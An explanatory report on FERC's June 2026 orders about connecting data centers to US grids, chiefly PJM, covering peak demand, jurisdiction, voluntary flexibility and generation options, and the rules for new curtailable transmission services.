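# Bringing Power and Cutting Demand at Peak: Data Centers under FERC's June 2026 Orders

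## The grid, peak demand and who regulates a data center's connection

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity in the United States. On June 18, 2026, it issued six parallel orders, one for each regional grid operator under its jurisdiction, telling them to defend or change their rules for connecting data centers and other very large users of power. A grid operator runs a region's high-voltage network and power markets under a tariff, a rulebook filed with FERC that sets its services, prices and conditions. The orders favor data centers that arrange new power plants or accept cuts to their power when the grid is strained. These steps are voluntary and lead to a faster connection, though many accounts describe them as conditions for connecting.

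PJM Interconnection (PJM), the largest of the six operators, covers 13 states and the District of Columbia, from Chicago to the mid-Atlantic coast. Its territory includes the dense cluster of data centers in northern Virginia. *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC's June order to PJM, includes comments from two industry groups that put the region's share of future US data center development at up to 70 percent.

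### Power, energy and the peak

Power is the rate at which a user draws electricity, measured in megawatts (MW), and energy is that rate multiplied by time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh in a day. A factory that draws 300 MW for eight hours uses the same amount of energy but needs three times the wire and generating capacity. Grids store only a little electricity, so generation has to match use from second to second. A region therefore needs enough equipment to meet its peak demand, which is its use in the highest hour of the year.

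For the rest of the year much of that equipment stands idle. The load forecast that PJM (2026) published in January implies a summer peak of 156,373 MW for 2026 and annual energy use of 856,075 gigawatt-hours (a gigawatt, GW, is 1,000 MW). That energy use averages about 97,700 MW over the year's 8,760 hours, or 62 percent of the peak. A grid that could not serve a customer at full draw all year may therefore be able to serve the same customer if it uses less power when supply is tightest.

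Data centers use power at a fairly even rate day and night, which raises average use relative to the peak. PJM expects its summer peak to rise by 65,733 MW between 2026 and 2036, and its annual energy use by 581,554 gigawatt-hours. The extra energy is equivalent to roughly 66,000 MW running around the clock, almost the same as the rise in the peak, so the added demand is nearly flat overall. Average use would climb to about 74 percent of the peak. Owners of plants and lines have long shut equipment down for maintenance in spring and fall, when mild weather lowers demand. Souder (2026), PJM's head of system operations, writes in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* that this seasonal relief has weakened, partly because most new demand comes from large users with a steadier draw.

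PJM set its record peak of 165,563 MW in the summer of 2006. *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that on July 2, 2026, during a heat wave, the grid operator thought it might break that record and had approval to curtail data centers and other large loads "as a last resort". Load reached about 162.7 GW between 5 and 6 p.m. that day, according to *高温叠加AI需求，美国最大电网逼近历史用电极限* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg story. Some customers had already cut their use under contract by then, and PJM said the next day that demand might have passed the record without those cuts. In May, PJM had expected a summer peak of about 156 GW.

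### Too few wires or too few power plants

A new data center can run into two separate limits, which public discussion often merges. The lines and transformers leading to the site may be unable to carry the extra power, or the region's power plants may be unable to meet peak demand. Fixing one problem may not fix the other. A new line to the data center's area adds no generation, and a new plant does not help the site if its power has to arrive over a congested line.

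To find the transmission limit, engineers add the proposed load to a model of the network and check whether any line overheats or any voltage goes out of bounds, including when a major line or generator is out of service. If either happens, the network needs an upgrade, meaning new or strengthened transmission equipment. Upgrades can be expensive. In one comment that FERC cites, Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, attributes about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM to some 10 GW of load growth, mostly from data centers, in the zone of the Virginia utility Dominion. In another, the utility AES Ohio forecasts more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its present peak.

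These upgrades take years, and a customer's type of transmission service matters during the wait. Firm service reserves capacity on the network, and the operator cuts it only in emergencies. Non-firm service uses leftover capacity, and the operator may cut it whenever that capacity runs out. A site that must wait for a new line to get firm service could in principle start on non-firm service, because the existing line has spare capacity in most hours.

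Firm transmission service reserves capacity on transmission lines but doesn't guarantee enough generation to supply the customer. If the whole region runs short of generation, the grid operator first calls on customers who have agreed to reduce their use for payment. As a last resort, it orders utilities to disconnect blocks of customers, which can include those with firm service. PJM's *Large Load Additions Pre-CIFP Education* (2025) lists this step as a "manual load dump".

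Because plants break down and weather varies, planners judge whether a region has enough generation by the probability of a shortfall. A region has resource adequacy when its generation and demand reduction can meet demand at all but very rare times. PJM's criterion allows a shortfall on about one day in ten years. The consultancy Synapse Energy Economics modeled a range of futures for the region in a study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, the state's utility regulator. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that in the worst of these futures, the region would run short on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times the criterion. This worst case should not be read as a prediction.

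PJM buys resource adequacy through a capacity market. In an auction, power plant owners commit to being available in a future year and are paid for that commitment in addition to what they earn from selling energy. The auctions are designed to take place three years ahead, according to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026), a June 9 decision on connecting power plants faster. Recent auctions have been held closer to the year they cover. The auction for the year beginning in June 2027 took place in December 2025 and secured less capacity than PJM required.

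A plant seldom counts in the auction at its full rated output. Solar panels produce nothing after dark, gas plants can fail in deep cold, and batteries run down. PJM therefore estimates how much each kind of resource contributes when supply is tight, a measure called effective load-carrying capability (ELCC). The amount it counts is the plant's accredited capacity. A 400 MW plant with an accreditation of 50 percent counts as 200 MW, so a data center that offers to bring 500 MW of new generation may add much less than 500 MW of accredited capacity. A battery's accreditation depends heavily on how long it can discharge. When PJM set an entry threshold of 250 MW of accredited capacity for its faster track, it told FERC that at least four battery projects in its queue could meet it with four hours of storage, and eleven with ten hours.

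PJM expects to have 182,426 MW of operational capacity in the winter of 2026–27, against a peak of about 147,500 MW and exports of about 3,200 MW, according to *PJM Winter Outlook* (2026) on its news site, PJM Inside Lines. That leaves nearly 32,000 MW, but part of it has to cover breakdowns, and PJM says its reserve margins are tightening because demand is growing faster than supply.

### How much demand is coming

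In the June order, FERC cites a PJM forecast of 32 GW of growth in peak demand from 2024 to 2030, 30 GW of it from data centers. The figure comes from an August 2025 letter from PJM's board, and PJM has since lowered its near-term forecasts. Its January 2026 forecast is lower than the previous one for every year through 2032, by 4,414 MW for 2028 and 1,630 MW for 2031. FERC puts the reduction for 2030 at 875 MW, which would leave growth of about 31 GW. That reduction is oddly small compared with those for nearby years, such as the cut of about 4,600 MW for 2029 shown in slides from PJM (2026).

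Weaker expectations for electric vehicles and the economy explain part of the revision. The rest comes from stricter vetting of proposed data centers. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) explains that PJM has no queue of loads waiting to connect. PJM depends on utilities to report the large customers they expect. A developer can approach several utilities with the same project, so PJM now requires utilities to ask about duplicates. For the near-term years, PJM looks for a firm commitment, such as a construction agreement. For later years, it discounts less certain projects.

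Opinions differ on why the numbers are lower. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies attributed them to delays and "NOT weakness in demand", Utility Dive reported in January. PJM's own executives had been warning that the requests they received through utilities were inflated beyond reason, according to Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*. PJM's *2026 load forecast accuracy report* (2026) provides one small check on past forecasts. At the July 2025 peak, data centers in the Dominion zone drew 4,970 MW, 11 percent below the forecast of 5,563 MW, while those in the American Electric Power zone, centered on Ohio, drew slightly more than forecast. Errors of that size are tolerable in a short-range forecast, but they are little guide to the accuracy of forecasts for 2030, because most of the load in question has yet to be built.

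PJM's longer-term forecast of peak demand has risen. In early 2025, PJM expected its summer peak to reach 220 GW in 15 years; a year later, it forecast 222 GW within ten. Behr (2026) notes in *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand* that the new forecast has the peak growing by 3.6 percent a year over the decade, compared with 0.3 percent in the 2021 forecast. Almost all of this growth depends on data centers. The analysis firm Modo Energy calculates that large loads add 35.1 GW between 2026 and 2031, slightly more than the total growth of 34.6 GW, because other demand shrinks.

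Utilities lowered their large-load forecasts in the fall, and Jefferies analysts said that PJM might need as little as 630 MW from an emergency capacity purchase, down from its initial target of 6,800 MW, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. In November, state ratepayer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor asked PJM to delay its December capacity auction until it removes data centers from the forecast used for the auction. They argued that going ahead would threaten reliability and could cost consumers billions of dollars, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*. PJM uses the same forecast to decide how much capacity to buy and which transmission lines to plan, so an overestimate makes customers pay for too much of both, and an underestimate leaves the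 region short of both. The next forecast is due in January 2027.

### Who decides what

The Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between FERC and the states. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, meaning sales to companies that resell the power. The states regulate retail sales to final customers, local distribution, where facilities are built and what kinds of generation are used. Most of Texas has its own grid. Wholesale trade on that grid does not count as interstate commerce, so its operator received no order in June.

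A data center is normally a retail customer. It buys power from a utility or another supplier on terms that fall under state law, and FERC has no authority over that sale. The supplier needs transmission service from the grid operator to deliver the power, which makes it an "Eligible Customer" under the operator's tariff. PJM's definition covers utilities, power marketers and companies that generate electricity for resale. It also covers a retail customer that buys transmission service separately from its power, where a state requires that option or a utility offers it. FERC therefore regulates most data centers indirectly, by setting rules for "Eligible Customers on behalf of large loads".

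FERC concludes that it has jurisdiction over the study done before a large load connects to the grid. In that study, the grid operator or the transmission owner checks whether the network can serve the load and determines which upgrades are necessary. The cost of those upgrades enters transmission rates, and FERC has exclusive jurisdiction over the terms of interstate transmission and over practices that directly affect them. The Supreme Court gave FERC's position some support in 2002, when it upheld the agency's authority over transmission that retail customers buy separately from electricity. But in 2016 the Court approved a reading that confines FERC to practices that directly affect wholesale rates. A challenger would presumably argue that the study's effect is not direct.

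FERC leaves states to regulate the terms of retail sales to data centers, who may make those sales, and the siting and construction of data centers. It declined to settle the other boundaries between federal and state authority. This approach is more cautious than Energy Secretary Chris Wright's October 2025 proposal that FERC standardize the procedures and agreements for connecting large loads.

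Because authority is divided, neither FERC nor the states can fulfill their duties alone. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission must by law ensure reliable service, but the state separated generation from its regulated utilities in the 1990s and now relies for supply on PJM's markets, which FERC oversees. FERC can approve a quicker way to connect new plants or a market that pays for them, but states and investors still largely decide what gets built and where.

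FERC can change a tariff through two procedures. In one, under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, the grid operator proposes a change and FERC decides whether it is just and reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. The proposal does not have to be the best available. When opponents of PJM's faster track for power plants suggested alternatives, FERC said it did not have to compare them with PJM's plan, and it accepted the plan.

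Section 206 puts the burden of proof on FERC or whoever brings a complaint. FERC must find the existing tariff unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory before it can impose a replacement. All six June orders are show cause orders, which open such a case. In a show cause order, FERC gives its preliminary view that the tariff is deficient and tells the operator to justify it or say how to repair it. The process can be slow. In an earlier case, on data centers that share a connection with a power plant, FERC issued its show cause order to PJM in February 2025, found the tariff unjust that December and set terms for the new services in June 2026, sixteen months after the case began. An operator can shorten the process by filing its own proposal under section 205, which FERC "strongly" encouraged PJM to do in the June show cause order.

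## What the June 2026 orders ask for and what they leave voluntary

The expectation that data centers should bring their own power or accept cuts developed in the eight months before the June orders. Parts of it appear in Energy Secretary Wright's October 2025 proposal, a January 2026 statement by the White House and the governors of the PJM states, and a pledge that technology companies made in March, none of which created a legal duty.

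### From the October proposal to the March pledge

On October 23, 2025, Wright sent FERC an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which outlines a possible rule and invites comments before the agency drafts one. His proposed standard procedures would have extended to loads that share a connection point with a power plant. According to FERC's summary, he also proposed that engineers study these loads together with power plants, because a large load at or near a new plant could need fewer network upgrades than the load or the plant would need alone. That argument concerns transmission lines, and the proposal did not expressly address the risk that a region runs short of power plants, though several parties raised that risk in their comments.

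On January 16, 2026, governors from the 13 PJM states met the White House's National Energy Dominance Council and issued a statement of principles that dealt mainly with power plants. They called on PJM to hold a special auction, starting no later than September, that would give new plants price certainty for 15 years. Suppliers would pay for it if they served new data centers that had neither secured their own new capacity nor agreed to be curtailable. The governors also wanted PJM to keep its price collar, the upper and lower limits on capacity prices, for two more auctions. FERC accepted that extension in April.

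The January statement comes closest of the three documents to "bring power or accept cuts", but it is about who pays. The principles, as FERC lists them, would not stop a data center that refused both from connecting, but its supplier would bear part of the auction's cost.

PJM's board published its own plans on the same day. It proposed a voluntary program for large customers who bring new generation in step with their demand, and a faster connection track for plants that offset large loads. It also proposed a framework called "connect and manage" for new large loads that bring no matching generation. In specific circumstances, PJM would curtail some of these loads before calling on the customers it pays to cut their use as an emergency approaches. This framework came much closer to a condition than anything in FERC's June orders, and some accounts that describe the orders as conditions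 may have confused the two.

In the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which President Trump published by proclamation in March 2026, companies that develop data centers promise to shield retail customers from higher electricity prices. FERC welcomed the pledge in its June order to PJM. Commissioner David Rosner described the order's cost rules as a way to make the companies keep their promise.

In April, FERC committed to act on Wright's proposal by the end of June, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. FERC says its staff reviewed more than 3,500 pages of public comments.

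### Deadlines, a report on generation and existing deals

FERC addressed each order to a grid operator and the companies that own its transmission lines. In the order to PJM, FERC finds that the tariff "appears to be" unjust and unreasonable because it lacks certain provisions for large loads. That preliminary finding did not change any tariff. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that the orders prescribe no rules that the operators must adopt.

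PJM and its transmission owners had 60 days, until August 17, to answer. Anyone else with an interest then had 30 days to respond. FERC preferred a section 205 proposal, so it offered to pause the case for up to 90 days while PJM and its members worked one out. To get a pause, PJM had to apply within 45 days, describe the coming proposal in detail and say when it would file it. The longest possible pause would have ended in mid-November. FERC warned that it would view requests for more time "with great disfavor".

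FERC also set the earliest refund date the law allows, the day notice of the case appeared in the Federal Register. If it finds the tariff unjust, it can order refunds of excess charges back to that date.

PJM had a shorter deadline, 30 days, to report how it intended to ensure enough generation for existing and new large loads. The report had to cover every proposal under discussion, with a schedule of votes and the expected date of each filing. FERC wrote that PJM's existing efforts might fall short because older plants are retiring and supply is tightening. But it did not find the tariff unjust for failing to secure enough capacity, and the order requires only information from PJM on whether the region as a whole will have enough power plants.

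FERC wrote that it wanted "prospective reforms" and did not mean to disrupt existing commercial arrangements. Any new tariff provisions should therefore start after a reasonable transition and leave time to finish agreements that are nearly complete when PJM files. FERC Chairman Laura Swett said that this protection gives investors certainty. The commission asked for further argument on how long the transition should last.

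### The threshold is 50 MW

In its June order to PJM, FERC suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site that has a peak demand of at least 50 MW and connects to the transmission system above 69 kilovolts (kV). The definition excludes co-located loads, which connect on a power plant's side of the point where the plant meets the grid. Some accounts say the June orders apply to loads above 20 MW, but the National Law Review explains that this figure comes from Wright's October proposal. Some commenters on that proposal wanted a threshold as high as 250 MW.

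A customer has to meet every part of this test, so a 40 MW data center falls outside it, and so does a 60 MW data center that connects at 69 kV or below. The definition is only a suggestion, and FERC invited PJM to propose one that suits its network.

The National Law Review says the definition follows one FERC had already accepted for Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the operator for much of the Great Plains. SPP's version is wider because it also includes loads of 10 MW or more that connect at 69 kV or below, and it counts increases in existing loads as well as new loads. An operator that copied FERC's wording might leave out a large expansion of an existing data center.

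### What every large load would face

Much of the order to PJM concerns terms that would apply to all large loads, flexible or not. FERC mainly objects that PJM's tariff has no specific procedure for studying these loads. Requests to connect go to the transmission owners, each with its own process, and PJM then checks the effects on the wider network. FERC suggests letting suppliers apply at any time on a data center's behalf and giving them the results within 60 to 90 days. To discourage speculative projects, it suggests a non-refundable fee, financial commitments or milestones that become stricter as the study advances, and disclosure of similar requests pending for the same customer.

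The study would also have to consider equipment that gets more out of existing lines, such as devices that steer power away from overloaded circuits. If the engineers chose a conventional upgrade, they would have to show why these alternatives were unworkable, or were neither cheaper nor faster. Commissioner Judy Chang cites a project in San Jose, California, where Pacific Gas & Electric installed such devices and could then deliver another 100 MW of firm power over existing lines. This kind of upgrade could shorten a data center's wait without requiring it to cut demand.

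Once a large load is running, its supplier would have to send PJM hourly forecasts and live data. The supplier would also have to pay for equipment that lets PJM disconnect the load remotely when reliability requires it. FERC wants limits on how quickly the load's power use can change, and rules on staying connected through brief disturbances. It also proposes a cost recovery agreement that would require the supplier to pay a minimum amount toward new transmission, even if the data center uses less power than planned or never opens.

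If PJM adopts these terms, they will be compulsory, so even a data center that has refused every offer of flexible service could have a remote switch on its connection. The switch is for protecting the grid in rare events and does not commit the data center to regular cuts at peak.

### The two routes for volunteers

The voluntary parts of the order are in two passages. The first, paragraphs 85 to 87, covers data centers that are "willing and able" to limit their draw from the grid when it is under strain. PJM's tariff offers them network service, the usual firm service for a supplier's customers, and point-to-point service, which moves power between two named points. FERC finds these options too few and suggests adding the three services it had ordered for co-located loads: one that PJM may cut until the necessary upgrades are complete, and a firm and a non-firm service that each cover a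 fixed number of megawatts.

The word "willing" matters legally because FERC writes that PJM's existing services "remain just and reasonable options" for flexible large loads. A data center that could reduce its use at peak may therefore still have its supplier request ordinary firm service. If the supplier picks one of the new services, the data center must have controls or protection systems that hold its draw to the approved level.

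In the second passage, paragraphs 88 to 101, FERC discusses how new power plants are studied. PJM studies a new plant assuming that its output may flow across the wider network. If the plant runs only to supply a nearby data center, little of that power travels far, and a study that ignores the data center may identify unnecessary upgrades. Eolian, a developer, told FERC that this had happened to it in PJM. It said that the study left out load Eolian thought reasonable to expect, the upgrades became too expensive, and the sponsors canceled the project.

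FERC therefore suggests connection services for plants whose owners commit to limiting output. In one version, the owner matches the plant's output to the hourly forecast of a large load nearby, for example within two substations. In another, a new plant and a new load share the connection of an existing plant and never send out more than the existing plant's agreement allows. A third serves a new plant and a large co-located load that together send no power to the grid. FERC told PJM it could combine these approaches or design its own.

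The commitment in this passage covers how the owner runs the plant and does not require anyone to build one. Neither passage requires a data center to build, buy or contract for generation, or to accept curtailment as a condition of connecting. The phrase "Bring Your Own New Generation" appears only twice in the body of the order, both times preceded by "voluntary" and describing PJM's own program. FERC would also have had trouble going further, since it acknowledges in the same passage that states have exclusive authority over resource planning and the generation mix.

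### How the other five orders differ

The remaining orders went to SPP, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), and the operators for California, New York and New England. FERC sorts the reforms into five categories: study procedures, protection against cost shifting, co-located loads and generators on a customer's side of the meter, services for flexible loads, and generators that serve nearby loads. According to the law firm Baker Botts, MISO and the three coastal operators must address all five. PJM's order omits co-location, which FERC is handling in the separate case that began in February 2025.

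SPP's order differed most from the others because SPP had already done much of what FERC wanted. In January 2026, FERC accepted SPP's study process for large loads, which Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) describes as designed to support a decision within 90 days. An applicant pays a nonrefundable $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit, plus another $200,000 if the project needs a detailed simulation of very fast electrical disturbances. At the same time, FERC approved a companion process for power plants that serve a large load no more than two substations away. On June 5, less than two weeks before the six orders, FERC approved a service that lets SPP's large loads run on interruptible power for up to seven years while they wait for upgrades or new supply.

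FERC drew much of what it suggested elsewhere, including the two-substation example, from these rules. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026) notes that every order except SPP's names four areas where the tariff's study rules are unclear. For PJM, these are the definition of a large load, the application and study procedures, the operating requirements, and the standard contract terms that would make those requirements enforceable. SPP still had to answer its order by the same deadline.

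California's operator does not offer the standard transmission services that FERC created in the 1990s and that most other regions still use, so it cannot simply add PJM's new services to an existing list. The regions also divide planning differently between the operator and the transmission owners, and FERC let each region set its own definition and operating requirements.

### Why FERC issued orders instead of a national rule

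All five commissioners supported the order to PJM, and each attached a statement. FERC Chairman Swett gives two reasons for opening six separate cases instead of writing a single rule. First, the regions' approaches had diverged since October, as SPP's new rules show, and a single rule would have had to accommodate those differences anyway. Second, a rule would have taken longer, because it requires a formal proposal, a final version, appeals to the commission and then filings from every company it covers. Swett cites Order No. 2023, on connecting power plants, which began with an advance notice in July 2021 and still had unfinished compliance filings in June 2026, though she does not claim that a rule on large loads would have taken as long.

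Her argument about speed is plausible but easy to overstate, since the co-location case against PJM also began with a show cause order and took sixteen months. The six regions account for nearly two-thirds of the load that pays FERC-regulated rates, and FERC only encouraged utilities elsewhere to file their own proposals. Swett left open the possibility of a rule later. Wright, who had asked for a rule, did not object to the change of method, and he and his deputy welcomed the orders in a statement the same day (Department of Energy, 2026).

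Commissioner Lindsay See focuses her statement on the states, and she wants FERC's action to support their work without overriding it. Her view helps explain why the order gives so much space to publishing upgrade costs, which state regulators need to know before they can charge the right customers. There is no federal duty to bring generation, but a state could presumably impose one through the retail terms it controls.

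Rosner argues for connecting data centers' own generation faster. When engineers study a plant and a load separately, each can appear to need upgrades that the pair would not. A joint study avoids those unnecessary upgrades, so both can connect sooner and at lower cost. He writes that FERC must "create incentives" for customers to bring new generation, and he considers faster connection one of them.

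Chang is the most cautious of the five. She calls the new transmission services a "fundamental paradigm shift" from arrangements that have lasted three decades, and she expects them to mean running the grid "tighter", with more reliance on batteries, backup plants and load controls at peak. That could use the network more efficiently or create unforeseen reliability risks, so she asks for detailed evidence from each region on the effects on planning, markets and other customers. She also points out a drawback of Swett's approach, which is that rules on contested cases restrict private discussions between the commissioners and the parties, including state regulators, so FERC depends more heavily on what people put in writing.

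### Whether voluntary terms can work

Because these terms are voluntary, a data center can decline to bring generation or be flexible and still add its full demand to the peak. On costs, Chang writes that voluntary commitments "may fall short of optimal protection" for other customers. The Transmission Access Policy Study Group, which represents utilities that depend on other companies' transmission lines, told FERC not to rely on transmission owners to offer cost agreements voluntarily. FERC largely agreed and proposed to make those agreements compulsory, but it proposed no comparable requirement for generation.

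Reform is not voluntary for the grid operators. Commissioner David LaCerte warns that if they fail to offer adequate reforms, the commission will write the terms itself, and that he is "prepared to play jurisdictional hardball". He is giving the operators the first chance because, he says, federal agencies seldom produce the best solutions. His warning is aimed at operators that fail to create the options and puts no pressure on a data center that ignores them.

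A data center might accept cuts at peak in order to open sooner. Suppose the lines to a 300 MW site can carry only 200 MW at peak, and the upgrade will take four years. If the owner insists on firm service for the full 300 MW, it must wait for the upgrade. If it accepts cuts to the last 100 MW, it may be able to open years earlier and run at full power in most hours. Its supplier's service agreement and the controls on its connection then bind it to that choice.

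This incentive works only where transmission is the bottleneck. A 300 MW data center on a strong part of the network might need no upgrade. It could then take firm service at once, even though the region's plants cannot meet peak demand, and would gain no time by being flexible. Lower transmission charges might still attract it to flexible service, but perhaps not enough to outweigh the value of uninterrupted computing. The June order to PJM contains no remedy for this case beyond the 30-day report, so any other remedy would have to come from PJM's own proposals or from the states.

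## Transmission service that can be cut at peak

The three services that FERC suggests for flexible large loads come from its case on co-located data centers in PJM. FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), issued in December, requires PJM to create them. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), issued the same day as the six show cause orders, contains most of their prices and conditions. SPP already has a similar service.

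PJM's ordinary network service gives a supplier the right to draw power for its customers at any time, so PJM and the transmission owners plan the lines for those customers' full demand. For a co-located data center, they plan for gross demand, which is all the power the site uses, including what comes from the plant next door. If a data center has its own 300 MW plant, PJM could strengthen lines to carry 300 MW that the operator never plans to draw from the grid. FERC found the tariff unjust partly because it offered such a data center no alternative.

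The supplier of a co-located data center must now choose either network service, with an interim version available while it waits for upgrades, or one of two kinds of contract demand service. According to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Directs Co-Location Reforms in PJM* (2025), the only way around this choice is to disconnect the plant from PJM and run the site as an island. In June, FERC extended the new services to other loads with generation on the customer's side of the meter, but not to data centers without such generation.

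The supplier always requests the service. One electric cooperative feared it would have to pay for its customers' failures, and FERC answered that a data center cannot force its supplier to take a service the supplier does not want. A data center willing to be flexible therefore needs a supplier that will sign the contract and accept its penalties.

### Interim service while upgrades are under way

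Interim non-firm service is for a supplier that wants network service but has to wait for upgrades. The supplier applies separately and pays an extra study fee. PJM works out with the transmission owner how much power the existing lines can reliably carry in the meantime. It uses the studies for the network request and adds more if needed. FERC gave PJM more discretion over these studies than over those for the other services because the arrangement is temporary. Once the upgrades are complete, the interim service converts automatically to network service.

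The interim service lets a data center start earlier by using whatever room the lines already have, but it does not avoid any upgrades. The supplier pays the full network rate for transmission but nothing for generation capacity, because PJM buys none on its behalf.

PJM may cut interim service when transmission lines lack capacity or when the region is short of generation or reserves. It makes these cuts before cutting any firm service and before calling on the customers it pays to reduce demand as an emergency approaches. The power company Constellation objected to cuts for lack of generation. FERC allowed them, but it does not let PJM keep a customer on interim service after the upgrades are complete just because generation is still short.

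While PJM is cutting the interim service, a data center also may not draw on its own plant if the plant is a capacity resource, meaning it must serve the whole region. The restriction does not apply to a plant that is not yet a capacity resource. An owner who wants the plant as a backup may therefore have to keep it out of the capacity market and give up the income.

### Contract demand service

Contract demand service caps the megawatts a site may draw from the grid. The supplier chooses the cap, which does not have to match the site's demand or the size of its plant.

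Firm contract demand service has the same priority as network service up to the contracted amount. PJM plans its lines to carry that amount and buys generation capacity for it. FERC told PJM to study these requests in the same groups, or clusters, as other firm service requests, and to base the price on the network rate. A 300 MW site that contracts for 200 MW pays for 200 MW, and PJM does not have to build lines for the other 100 MW.

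To raise the ceiling, a supplier must apply again and go through another study, so a data center that will open in phases may do better to reserve its final demand at the start. Ending the service requires 42 months' notice. Any part of a site's demand that has been on firm service must stay off non-firm service for five years. Without that rule, suppliers could drop firm service whenever they expected capacity prices to rise.

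Under non-firm contract demand service, the supplier reserves an amount of transmission service for a set period, and PJM grants the reservation if there is enough spare capacity. PJM does not plan lines or buy generation for this service, so the service should not cause upgrades. PJM may cut it for the same reasons and at the same stage as interim service. PJM told FERC that it was unlikely to provide the service at peak times.

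| Service in PJM | What PJM plans and buys | When PJM may cut it | Transmission price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network service | Lines and generation for full demand | Emergencies only | Network rate |
| Interim non-firm | Lines for full demand, once upgrades are complete; no generation for now | Lines or generation short | Network rate |
| Firm contract demand | Lines and generation up to the ceiling | Emergencies only | Network rate, up to the ceiling |
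| Non-firm contract demand | Nothing | Lines or generation short | Below the firm rate, on the amount reserved |

The transmission owners wanted to be able to charge as much for non-firm contract demand service as for firm, and to consider discounts once they had data on how customers used the non-firm service. FERC refused because the non-firm service is inferior and the owners would learn little about which discounts might attract customers by charging full price. It ordered them to propose a lower maximum price or a discount open to everyone.

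PJM had also proposed two limits on the service, both of which FERC rejected. PJM wanted to offer non-firm service only when a site's own plant was out of order, and to make each supplier's contracts add up to the site's gross demand. A site that wanted no grid power would have had to request non-firm service for its full demand and, if the lines lacked room, take firm service instead, along with any upgrades. Two clean energy trade groups pointed out that sites supplied by solar or wind power would suffer most, because solar and wind output often falls short when nothing is broken.

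PJM's market monitor went further and called the non-firm service untenable. It argued that power plants break down often enough that data centers would use the service regularly, and that the system would become unmanageable if most of them did. FERC replied that heavy use would simply lead to frequent cuts, and that anyone who dislikes the cuts can ask for firm service. This is a fair description of non-firm service, but it means a data center's cuts depend partly on how many others choose the service.

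Customers also know little about when the cuts will come. In June, PJM had not yet decided which kind of non-firm service it would cut first, and FERC told it to decide. But FERC did not require PJM to put the exact trigger for a cut in the tariff, and left details like this to manuals and individual contracts. The trade groups warned that customers without any forecast of cuts would choose network service instead. FERC did order an annual report on the new services, and suggested that it include how often and by how much PJM cuts them in each zone.

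### Why a site that draws nothing still takes service

Even if a co-located data center plans to take no power from the grid, its supplier must take non-firm contract demand service at 0 MW. While connected, the site and its power plant run in step with the grid and depend on it. FERC identifies two services that every such site uses: regulation, the constant fine adjustment of power plants that keeps supply equal to demand, and black start, the ability of certain plants to restart the grid after a blackout. The supplier pays for both based on the site's gross demand, even though it reserves 0 MW of transmission.

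The 0 MW reservation also makes clear that the site has no contractual right to grid power. PJM objected that some demand would then go unstudied. FERC disagreed, because PJM already models how the whole site behaves in a disturbance, whatever service the site takes. Only the study of power flowing in from the grid leaves out the megawatts the supplier has not requested.

The transmission owners wanted these sites to pay more through a "Grid Reliance Charge" on all demand above the contracted or reserved amount, starting from 25.8 percent of the network rate. The power producer Vistra replied that regulation and black start make up only 0.5 percent of PJM's monthly billings. FERC found too little evidence of what the connection costs or is worth, and declined to set a charge for now. Commissioner Chang remains concerned that sites taking little or no service could shift costs to others, and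 is prepared to reopen the question on FERC's own initiative, according to Troutman Energy Report.

### Holding a site to its limit

Suppose a data center runs on its own 300 MW plant and has a 0 MW reservation. If the plant fails and the computers keep running, the grid has to supply 300 MW at once over lines that nobody planned for that load. FERC therefore requires sites using any of the three new services to have equipment that limits their draw from the grid. PJM had proposed to exempt firm contract demand service and rely on financial penalties instead, although it had argued elsewhere that penalties alone would not stop overuse.

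The simplest equipment measures the power entering the site and, if the flow exceeds the limit, lowers the site's demand, raises its plant's output or disconnects the site. Developers told FERC that this is much less complicated than a typical special protection scheme, which monitors equipment across the grid and acts automatically when something fails. A supplier may propose either kind, but it must pay for the studies, and PJM and the transmission owner must approve the design. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) adds that any special protection scheme must be fully redundant, so that a single fault cannot disable it.

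A site that exceeds its limit pays a penalty for every hour in which it does so during at least one five-minute interval. FERC adopted the transmission owners' framework and set the rate at twice the price of firm contract demand service. In their formula, the basic charge for an hour is:

Largest excess in MW × penalty rate per MW for one hour × number of five-minute intervals over the limit

If a site with a 200 MW limit draws 210 MW for 15 minutes, it exceeds the limit by 10 MW for three five-minute intervals. At twice the firm rate for each interval, the charge is 10 × 2 × 3, or 60 times the firm price of 1 MW for an hour. Reserving the extra 10 MW for that hour would have cost 10 times that price. Further charges apply if the site exceeds its limit repeatedly within the same day, week, month or year.

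PJM can also take the service away. It suspends service for up to 120 days the first time the control equipment malfunctions, while it investigates, and ends the agreement after a second malfunction. It also ends the agreement the second time a customer fails to follow an order to cut demand. PJM had wanted to disqualify customers after one such failure, but FERC thought that was too strict. The supplier can still apply for network service, but that service cannot start until any necessary upgrades are complete. A data center without enough generation of its own could therefore be without grid power for years, and that risk is probably a stronger deterrent than the fines.

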